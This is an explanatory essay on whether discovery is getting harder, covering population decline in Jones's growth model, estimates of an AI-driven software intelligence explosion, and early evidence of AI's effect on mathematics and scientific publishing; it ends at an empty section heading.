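A human population may not be able to sustain even a constant number of researchers. Jones cites United Nations figures from 2019 that put fertility at 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A stable population needs slightly more than two. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Dean Spears cites UN projections that world fertility will fall to two in 2064 and that population will peak in 2084. Hanson expects the peak several decades sooner.

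In Jones's model, a constant population improves technology without limit, however small the population is. But if population falls by a constant percentage each year, technology approaches a ceiling. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after the title of a book on falling birth rates.

The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work by today's staff. Putting 100 years into the constant-effort formula gives the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, so technology would stop about 60% above today's level. With the lower β that allows for duplicated work, Jones finds a ceiling about 90% above today's level. The falling population would create a ceiling even on Romer's assumption that discovery never gets harder, but it would be higher, at about 2.7 times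 today's level.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion without using β in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. Hanson grants that people try the easiest innovations first, but argues that growing wealth and knowledge make searching easier. Growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, so Hanson infers that the two effects roughly cancel. Jones instead argues that growth held steady because research effort kept rising.

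*How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* estimates how much innovation is left by assuming that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. Hanson adds up everything that a shrinking economy would ever produce, then calculates how many years of continued growth would produce the same amount. If the economy doubles every 24 years until the peak and then halves every 60 years, the result is 43 years. Adding 30 years of growth before the peak brings the total to about 73. This total would be 58 years if the economy halved every 30 years, and 92 if it halved every 120. Innovation would not restart until well after fertility rose again, perhaps many centuries later.

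A reader of Hanson's essay objects that innovation has caused population growth more than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth as many people. In Jones's equation, a lasting improvement in institutions is a one-off increase in c, which has the same effect as a one-off increase in staff. It would raise the ceiling, but there would still be one if population kept falling.

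Better education has the same limitation. To make up for an ever-smaller population, each generation would have to be more capable than the last by a constant percentage. Jones considers this unlikely, because every child starts from nothing and sixteen years of school can teach only so much. A larger share of people could go into research, but *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, points out that this share has a limit and that each additional researcher would probably achieve less.

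A government could try to raise the birth rate, but in Jones's model it can act too late. Part of the case for having more children is that their discoveries will benefit everyone. As population falls and knowledge accumulates, an extra person's discoveries add less and less to what people already know. Under Jones's main assumptions, once TFP growth falls below about 0.1% a year, even the policy that is best for present and future generations no longer restores growth, and population eventually declines for good. Jones presents this as a neglected possibility, not a forecast.

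These calculations also assume that no technology is ever lost. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's observation that the technology of the Tasmanians declined over thousands of years. If society lost just 0.01% of its technology each year, a constant research staff with a β of 3 could never get beyond about 4.6 times today's level, because at that level each year's discoveries would only replace what was lost. This limit may not apply to a regime that could store its goals without error for millions of years, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman envisage, because it could presumably store its engineering manuals too.

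### Researchers who are not born

Jones names AI as one of the ways out of the Empty Planet, and Hanson makes an exception for human-level AI that is cheap enough to replace the missing people. Hanson thought building such AI before the pause would be challenging, but AI has since advanced so quickly that a deadline several decades away looks easy to meet.

The number of AI researchers depends on chips and electricity, not on births, so with them research effort would no longer be tied to population. If they only replaced the people who were no longer there, research effort would stay constant. Technology would then have no ceiling, and would grow 31-fold over a million years instead of stopping at 1.6 times today's level. If companies put a very large number of AI researchers to work and then could not add more, progress would surge and then slow down over a long period, much as in the thousandfold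 example.

If the number of AI researchers kept growing, the rule for rising effort would apply again. With β at 3, effort growing by 30% a year would sustain technological growth of 10% a year until materials or energy ran short. Growth could be faster still if AI researchers used their discoveries to make more and better AI researchers, though the recent models that Bazzichi and colleagues survey give different answers on whether weak links would prevent this.

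### How far to trust the equation

Projecting a million years ahead from less than a century of data is bold but not absurd, because the projected change in technology is much smaller than the timescale suggests. American TFP has doubled about twice since 1930, and the constant-effort example adds five more doublings. The equation therefore has to hold over two or three times the range of technology for which there is evidence.

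β need not stay constant over that range. It differs so much between chips and corn that the figure for the whole economy must depend partly on which industries are large at the time. If a new field with a low β came to dominate research, as computing might have done, progress would slow less than the formula predicts. It would slow more if discoveries became harder at an increasing rate, for instance because some technologies were approaching physical limits.

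The constant-effort formula also fails when applied to the past, mainly because research effort was not constant then. With a β of 3 and growth of 1% a year, it puts the level of technology 33 years ago at zero. Groth and colleagues do not consider this kind of failure a serious problem, because a pattern of growth may belong to one historical period and its institutions. If so, the pattern may not hold for the next million years either.

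Finally, A measures productivity, not how much trouble an invention causes a government. If each idea raises productivity by 1%, the constant staff would find about 115 ideas in the first thousand years, then one every 4,300 years on average. But the staff would keep working throughout, and the equation does not cover anything they invent that leaves productivity unchanged. Bloom and colleagues estimated β for crops, chips and company sales, but not for weapons or ways of organising a revolt.

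## Could AI researchers outrun the decline?

A single large increase in research effort brings a burst of progress followed by a long slowdown. But AI might increase research effort repeatedly. Companies already use AI to improve AI, and better software lets the same computers do more research. If effort grew fast enough, progress could speed up even though each discovery was harder than the last.

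In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

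### How the loop works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with an example. A company has enough computers to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers.

Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

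Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. However many doublings there were, they would all fit within eight months. Discovery gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

The same result follows from Jones's equation, in which the growth rate of the technology level A is c × S × A^(−β). If research effort S rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long.

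Writers on AI usually describe this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this simple model, r is 1/β.

| r | β | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1/2 | 2 | Twice as long | 31 years |
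| 1/3 | 3 | Four times as long | 341 years |

With an r of 2, the doubling times (1 year, then 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on) add up to about 3.4 years, after which the formula gives infinite technology. Nobody expects this, so some limit must take effect before then.

The last row uses the β of 3 that economists estimate for the whole economy, and the loop soon fades. Computer chips have a β of 0.2, which gives a much higher r of 5, but companies need years to build factories for new chips. They can use better software almost immediately, so most of the debate is about software, which here means everything that improves AI apart from more or better hardware.

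### Is r above 1 for AI software?

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. They usually measure software by how much computing it takes to train an AI system to a fixed level of performance. The research group Epoch AI did this for image-recognition programs, measuring effort by the number of researchers. According to Eth and Davidson, Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

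Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later produced estimates for three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for these estimates. Only one of the three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates what r would be once AI had taken over all AI research. It starts from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 and adjusts it in five steps.

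1. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies of the old AI.
2. They raise it to 4 for improvements that companies make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools.
3. They lower it to 3, because in their scenario the computing power available for experiments stops growing.
4. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get ever larger computers on which new kinds of algorithm become worthwhile.
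5. They lower it to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits.

The final estimate is close to the starting figure only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. An error in any one of them could easily move r from one side of 1 to the other, so Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as a research input alongside people. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the total research input both roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1. This estimate is also rough, because they don't know how companies divide their spending between people and computers.

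| What r measures | Estimate from | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Epoch AI | 1.6 | – |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.8 | – |
| Three areas of AI research | Ho and Whitfill | 1.2–1.9 | 0.4–3.2 |
| AI software with fixed hardware | Eth and Davidson | – | 0.5–2 |
| AI software after full automation | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
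| AI algorithms, counting computing as an input | Cunningham and colleagues | about 1 | – |

These figures are not fully independent, because both Forethought papers rely on Epoch AI's work. The data are also thin. Ho and Whitfill, for instance, count the people who have published papers in a field, which misses anyone who contributes from a neighbouring field. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and this omission would make them too low. The evidence shows that r is much higher for AI software than for the economy as a whole, but it does not show that r for AI software is above 1.

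Even if r is above 1, progress might speed up only slowly. Using the average of Ho and Whitfill's results, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the last. Progress would then become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

However, this calculation makes the odd assumption that doubling the number of researchers overnight would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, as Ho and Whitfill's results imply. Economists usually expect progress to be less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

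Davidson and Houlden assume it would be only about 1.2 times as fast, partly because the extra researchers would have to share the same computers. With that assumption and the same r, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last. Progress would then take about six years to become ten times as fast, and by then software would have to be nearly a trillion times better.

### How large would the first burst be?

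Whatever the value of r, the first AI able to do all AI research would greatly increase the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. They base this on the computers generating about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and on AI models using about 500,000 tokens for a research task that would take a person up to a working day. They allow for a tenfold error either way.

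The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, although the cost of running them would fall as software improved.

Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much research labour, but in their simple model software improves only about 15 times as fast, because the number of computers is fixed and some work is duplicated. They cautiously use a range of 2 to 32 times for the speed-up, with a median of 8.

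They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within a single year, and about a 20% chance that it would make at least ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. These estimates apply only if AI has already taken over all AI research and nobody pauses to check what it is doing. The estimates also assume that no computers are added, which makes them conservative.

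Most of the progress in these simulations comes from initially putting so many AI researchers to work, and little depends on runaway growth. If every quantity takes its median value, software at first doubles about every 11 days, and the loop shortens this only to about 10 days. After eight doublings, r falls below 1, because the model assumes that returns worsen steadily as software approaches its limits. By the end of the year, each doubling takes more than a month.

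A burst can happen even if r is below 1 from the start. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Do experiments need too much computing power?

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. According to Epoch AI, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of its models. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a month. A million AI researchers could choose those experiments much better than a thousand people could. But once they were choosing as well as possible, another million would add nothing until the company bought more computers.

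Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates of r may also be due to computers, because computing power grew quickly throughout the period they cover. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when they use little. If many discoveries depended on growing computing power, r would be lower once that growth stopped.

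Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. They argue that AI researchers could also find mistakes before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

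The first reply is weaker than it seems. If a company uses its more efficient software to train more advanced models, a full-scale experiment still takes as much of its computing power as before, so it can't run any more of them. The reply about small experiments matters most. Chan and colleagues take Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's study of the limited data available to suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows yet whether they do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power is inconclusive.

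In surveys that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of the computing power, their progress would be about 40% slower. If they are right, a shortage of computers would reduce the burst without preventing it. But they were guessing about a tenfold cut in computing power, and their answer may not hold for a workforce hundreds of times as large.

Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI can't reach an infinite level in a finite time if each round of AI improving AI takes a fixed time, however much each model improves on the last. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but runaway growth of that kind requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero.

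Companies could shorten training by accepting a smaller improvement in the model. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish it in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, and the results hardly changed. So training time is a strong argument against a literal explosion but a weak one against a few years of very fast progress.

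### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help its own developers for progress to speed up without more people or computers. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, a 4.5-point gain in the index has to double the effective research effort just to keep the pace steady, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

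The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start of that period and quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey, each point added about 9%. Doubling efficiency would then increase research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is too high, but also that the gain per point is rising. Chan and colleagues believe newer systems are approaching the threshold.

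Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that step cuts the total cost quickly at first. But even if the step becomes free, the total falls only from $100 million to $50 million, and then progress stops until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and consider them likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others.

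The acceleration could also stay within a few fields. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It might therefore become very good at improving its own algorithms without getting much better at jobs where feedback is slow or unclear.

### When machines make more machines

If β is 3 for the economy as a whole, a feedback loop based only on better technology fades quickly. But an automated economy could also build more machines. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2019 model, growth can explode if AI takes over the production of goods as well as all of invention.

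Suppose robots do all the work, including making robots, and every 100 robots make 10 more each year. The number of robots then grows by 10% a year even if nobody discovers anything. If a fixed share of the robots do research, research effort also grows by 10% a year, enough to improve technology by about 3% a year with a β of 3.

Once technology has doubled, every 100 robots make 20 more each year. Research effort then grows by 20% a year and technology by more than 6%. Each improvement speeds up the growth that leads to the next. In this model, the growing difficulty of discovery delays the explosion but can't prevent it, for any fixed value of β. Only a shortage of something robots can't make, such as land or energy, would stop it.

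The result depends on automating everything, because any essential task left to people would be a weak link. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

### How much do weak links slow growth?

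*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. In this model, if machines did all of the software industry's tasks instantly and for free, total output would rise by less than 1%. If they did the same for thinking tasks that account for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

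Growth in the model comes mostly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and about four fifths by 2023. If tasks had stopped moving to machines in 1950, at least 87% of later TFP growth in American private business would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the tasks still done by people would have held output back.

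Research in the model follows the same pattern, with a β of 3. More automation raises output, which funds more research, which leads to more automation. How fast growth accelerates depends on how fast machines improve.

- If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are just 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth.
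- If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The explosion in the second case is slow because machines take decades to remove the last weak links. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between. They mark their paper as preliminary and call one of their measurements "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the estimate of how much faster machines improved than people in private business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The dates depend on this measurement, but the general argument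 about weak links doesn't.

### What the model leaves out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a growth economist of ten years ago would find little unfamiliar in how the model treats AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines and people across all tasks. In it, companies can't direct research at the tasks that hold them back, and AI can't improve itself separately from the rest of technology. The model also takes its numbers from past decades, although AI may have changed how research works.

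The point about directing research is strong. In the version of the model where the share of tasks done by people shrinks but never reaches zero, their wages still make up well over half of all income. Any company that automated one of those tasks would profit enormously, so researchers would presumably concentrate on automating them.

Coey also suggests adding AI "digital workers", whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. This would change the model less than it appears to, because its machines can already fully replace people in any task they are good enough to do. The outcome depends on how soon AI becomes good enough at the hardest tasks, which past data can't settle. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

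The model may also be too optimistic because it assumes that population grows by 1% a year. In the version where the share of tasks done by humans shrinks but never reaches zero, and machines improve as they have in private business, the long-run growth rate is proportional to population growth. It eventually reaches 19% a year if population grows by 1% a year, but falls to zero if population is constant.

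### The positions side by side

Others put less weight on both obstacles. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper from June 2026, treats the growing difficulty of research as perhaps only a minor friction. That may well be true at first, when AI researchers could outnumber human ones many times over. It is less convincing over longer periods, because the difficulty keeps compounding and the number of computers might not.

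The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that AI could improve its own software by more than about tenfold.

| Source | What to expect |
|---|---|
| *From AGI to ASI* | Harder research is perhaps a minor friction |
| Chan and colleagues | Progress could become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation, if r stays at its estimated level |
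| Davidson and Houlden | Probably at least three years of AI progress in one year after full automation, then a slowdown |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it is getting stronger |
| Ord | Very fast growth is possible, but runaway growth is harder to achieve than most models suggest |
| Erdil | AI working on its own software is unlikely to improve it by more than about tenfold |
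| Jones and Tonetti | Somewhere between 2.5% economic growth in 2075 and an explosion shortly before 2060 |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because some concern software progress and others concern economic growth. Software could improve a thousandfold in a year while the economy grew only slightly faster than before, since most of the economy would still be limited by the supply of people, buildings and machines. Erdil disagrees with the others mainly about how far software can improve without more hardware.

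### Outrunning the decline without reversing it

Even in an explosion, research productivity keeps falling as long as β is above zero. If β were 3 and AI doubled the economy's TFP ten times, maintaining the growth rate from before the explosion would take about a billion times as much research effort as it did then.

AI could therefore outrun the decline for years or decades, but doing so permanently would require either research effort that never stopped growing or a β of zero. Coey suggests that AI might lower β by making earlier work easier to find and combine, but unless β reached zero, this would only make the eventual slowdown gentler. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion very seriously, also say that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

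The brake could return even without such limits. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which machines never take over the last 3% of tasks. Growth accelerates for decades, then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5% a year, or a quarter of today's growth rate. If AI continues the pattern of private business, then for about 75 years a government could not tell from rising growth whether it was in this future or one in which machines take over everything and growth explodes.

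## What has AI done to research output so far?

AI has clearly raised research output in mathematics, and probably research productivity too. In other fields, scientists who use AI publish more papers and have more ideas to test, but there is little evidence yet that they make more discoveries from the same amount of research. Output figures alone can't show whether productivity has risen, because a laboratory that doubles both its budget and its discoveries is no more productive.

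### Old problems, solved cheaply

In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*. This is a real discovery, but one success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

OpenAI's release of October 6 comes closer to giving one. The company posted 722 manuscripts, written by the same model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Constantin reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Constantin also reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

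According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42% of them. Ninety of the problems appear on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated one manuscript and two others that depended on it.

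Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If every attempt cost $1,000, including the failures, the 4,000 attempts cost $4 million, enough to pay 40 researchers $100,000 each for a year. The attempts produced about nine results for each researcher the money could have paid, six of them full solutions, whereas few mathematicians solve even one long-open problem a year. If each failure cost ten times as much as a success, there would still be about one result per researcher.

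So the model produced far more mathematics per dollar of running costs than people do, but this leaves out the cost of developing it. If OpenAI had spent $1 billion on development and charged all of it to this release, each result would have cost as much as employing 27 researchers for a year. Since the same model can do many other things, mathematics should be charged for some of the development cost but not all of it.

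### Were the easy discoveries really gone?

Many of the problems AI has solved had been open for decades, some apparently because of neglect rather than extreme difficulty. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten earlier results from the company's models. Willison (2026) notes that the main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, and that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each one it solved. OpenAI did not report how many others it had tried.

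Publicly available models then solved at least one of the same problems when asked. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that often the only barrier was that nobody had asked a model the right question.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom made a similar point about an AI disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In a remark that circulated with Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, he said that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches that a person might think not worth the time. On this account, researchers had missed some good results because finding them would have taken too much patience.

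This weakens the idea that people had already made all the easy discoveries, but it doesn't rule out that easy discoveries are running out. AI may have raised c in Jones's equation, which brings only a one-time burst of discoveries, without lowering β, the difficulty exponent. We can't tell from one large release which of the two has changed.

A better test would give the same model the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems with increasing amounts of computing. If each further solution required much more computing than the last, depletion would still be occurring. The figures so far don't allow this comparison. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, compared with 9% in October, but the company may simply have attempted harder problems the second time.

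Famous open problems also accumulated over generations. AI could work through them much faster than mathematicians posed them, and the pace of progress would then depend on the supply of good new questions. Solving a problem often raises new ones, and OpenAI says the May disproof has already led to further work in mathematics and computer science.

### Twice as many mathematics papers

The effect of AI is also visible in the number of papers by ordinary researchers. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, analysed submissions to arXiv, where most mathematicians and physicists post new papers. Outside computer science, submissions have been 17% above their earlier trend since December 2025. The increase began two to four months after companies released AI models that could work on their own for long periods.

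| Field, excluding papers also listed under computer science | Submissions compared with trend, December 2025 to September 2026 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +27% | 6% | 44% |
| Statistics | +26% | 15% | 38% |
| Quantum physics | +18% | 13% | 34% |
| Condensed matter physics | +12% | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | +9% | 12% | 14% |
| Quantitative biology | −12% | 20% | −3% |

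The growth columns compare January to September with the same months a year before. The increase is largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. Within particle physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. This pattern doesn't match surveys of who uses AI tools. Mathematicians were the slowest to take up a popular AI coding agent, yet their output grew the most.

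Mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. The number of distinct authors in the month rose by 64%, which accounts for two thirds of the growth. The rest came from more papers per author and smaller teams. The number of trained mathematicians can't have grown that much in a year, so the average mathematician must be posting more often, unless many of the new authors come from outside the field.

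For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote a first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that the same work would have taken at least a week without the agent.

Submission counts show that the number of papers is now an even worse measure of discovery than before. In October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, complaining of thin, fragmented and machine-written work. Contaldi writes that the counts can't show whether mathematicians have established more results.

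Earlier chatbots had a much less visible effect on research output. From 2022 to late 2025, the number of papers outside computer science grew by about 8% a year, close to the long-run rate. Computer science grew much faster, but *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all of that growth to an increase in the number of authors.

This fits poorly with a well-known 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that scientists posted between 24% and 89% more papers after they began writing with AI. Contaldi describes a likely flaw in the study, which dated a scientist's adoption of AI from the first abstract that a detector flagged. Scientists are more likely to trigger the detector in months when they write many papers. Critics found that the same method produced an apparent gain even with made-up adoption dates.

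AI doesn't necessarily reduce the human work in each paper, either. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared papers by the same economists and found that when they disclosed using AI, they thanked 0.55 more research assistants on average and wrote papers about a tenth longer. This may be because economists who disclose AI use also keep better records of who helped them, or because easier analysis led them to take on larger projects. If projects did grow, counting only papers and authors would miss some of AI's benefit and some of the labour.

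AI could also reduce the supply of human researchers. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, mostly before the October release. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey spread informally by email and word of mouth, so the true share may be different. If many of them leave, AI would have to replace their work before it increased total research effort.

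### More ideas than laboratories can test

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, which draws on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and a survey of 637 American and British researchers. The researchers reported that using AI saved them about seven hours a week, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

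They spend part of this time checking the results. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. If someone who works 40 hours a week spends a quarter of the seven hours saved on checking, the net saving is a little over five hours, and output per hour rises by about 15%. If research productivity kept falling at its long-run American rate, the decline would cancel that gain in less than three years.

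Even this assumes that the saved hours lead to discoveries. About 44% of the researchers said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number of new ones it generates from ten to twenty a month. It still tests only ten, so the backlog grows by ten every month. The laboratory makes more discoveries only if it gets better at choosing which ten to test.

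AI might help with that choice, but the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses. About half the researchers said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, so the typical scientist may have saved less time than the respondents did.

Hall writes that drug discovery has not yet sped up comparably. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve has been roughly flat, but most of those approved in 2025 entered human trials years earlier, before today's AI existed, so the approvals are very little evidence of AI's effect. Automation of experiments has also been limited. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories mostly do some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder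 to automate.

Good evidence on new materials is even scarcer. MIT has disowned the best-known study of AI in a materials laboratory, which Aidan Toner-Rodgers released in 2024, so it can't be relied on.

### Are scientists crowding into the same topics?

AI could make individual scientists more productive and still slow discovery if it led them all to study the same things. In *Nature*, Hao and colleagues reported evidence of higher productivity and a narrower range of topics from 41.3 million natural science papers. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues give the main figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026). Scientists who use AI in their research publish 3.02 times as many papers as others and receive 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics shrinks by 4.63% as work with AI moves towards areas with plenty of data, and scientists engage with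 one another's work 22% less.

Productive scientists with large teams may be more likely to use AI, so the threefold difference doesn't mean that AI triples a scientist's output. The narrowing is small, and how much harm it does depends on whether the neglected topics would have produced useful results.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a similar change in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much vocabulary overlapped between pairs of papers from the same year. In mathematics and physics, the overlap hardly changed. In medicine and biology, it rose sharply after 2022, but mostly because journals had begun to include the same standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. Removing 105 stock phrases eliminated most of the change.

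Computer science did narrow, but the narrowing started well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. The data end in 2025, so they miss most of the surge that Contaldi found.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied computer science in more detail in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, using 7.2 million papers. They measured how unevenly the papers' keywords were distributed, on a scale where 0 means every keyword is equally common. The score barely changed from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to more than 55%, and more than half of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI.

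Most of this narrowing probably comes from AI as a research subject rather than as a tool, since the narrowing began when the transformer made AI more attractive to study. A smaller share for other topics doesn't necessarily mean less work on them. According to *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), AI-related papers at leading software engineering conferences rose from 50 out of 382 in 2018 to 421 out of 769 in 2025, while the number of other papers rose slightly, from 332 to 348.

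Lu and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that discovery gets harder because each breakthrough draws so many people to one approach that few are left working on the ideas the next breakthrough would need. To count the ideas in use, they treat each noun that appears in at least ten papers a year for two years running as an idea. The count rose to a new peak after each AI breakthrough and then fell, more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012.

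If this is right, progress depends on how researchers spread their attention, as well as on how many researchers there are and how much is left to find. A government could counter this kind of exhaustion by funding neglected topics, which would make it a less dependable brake than the depletion of ideas. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas, because a word can fall out of use while the idea survives under another name.

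### How good is the research itself?

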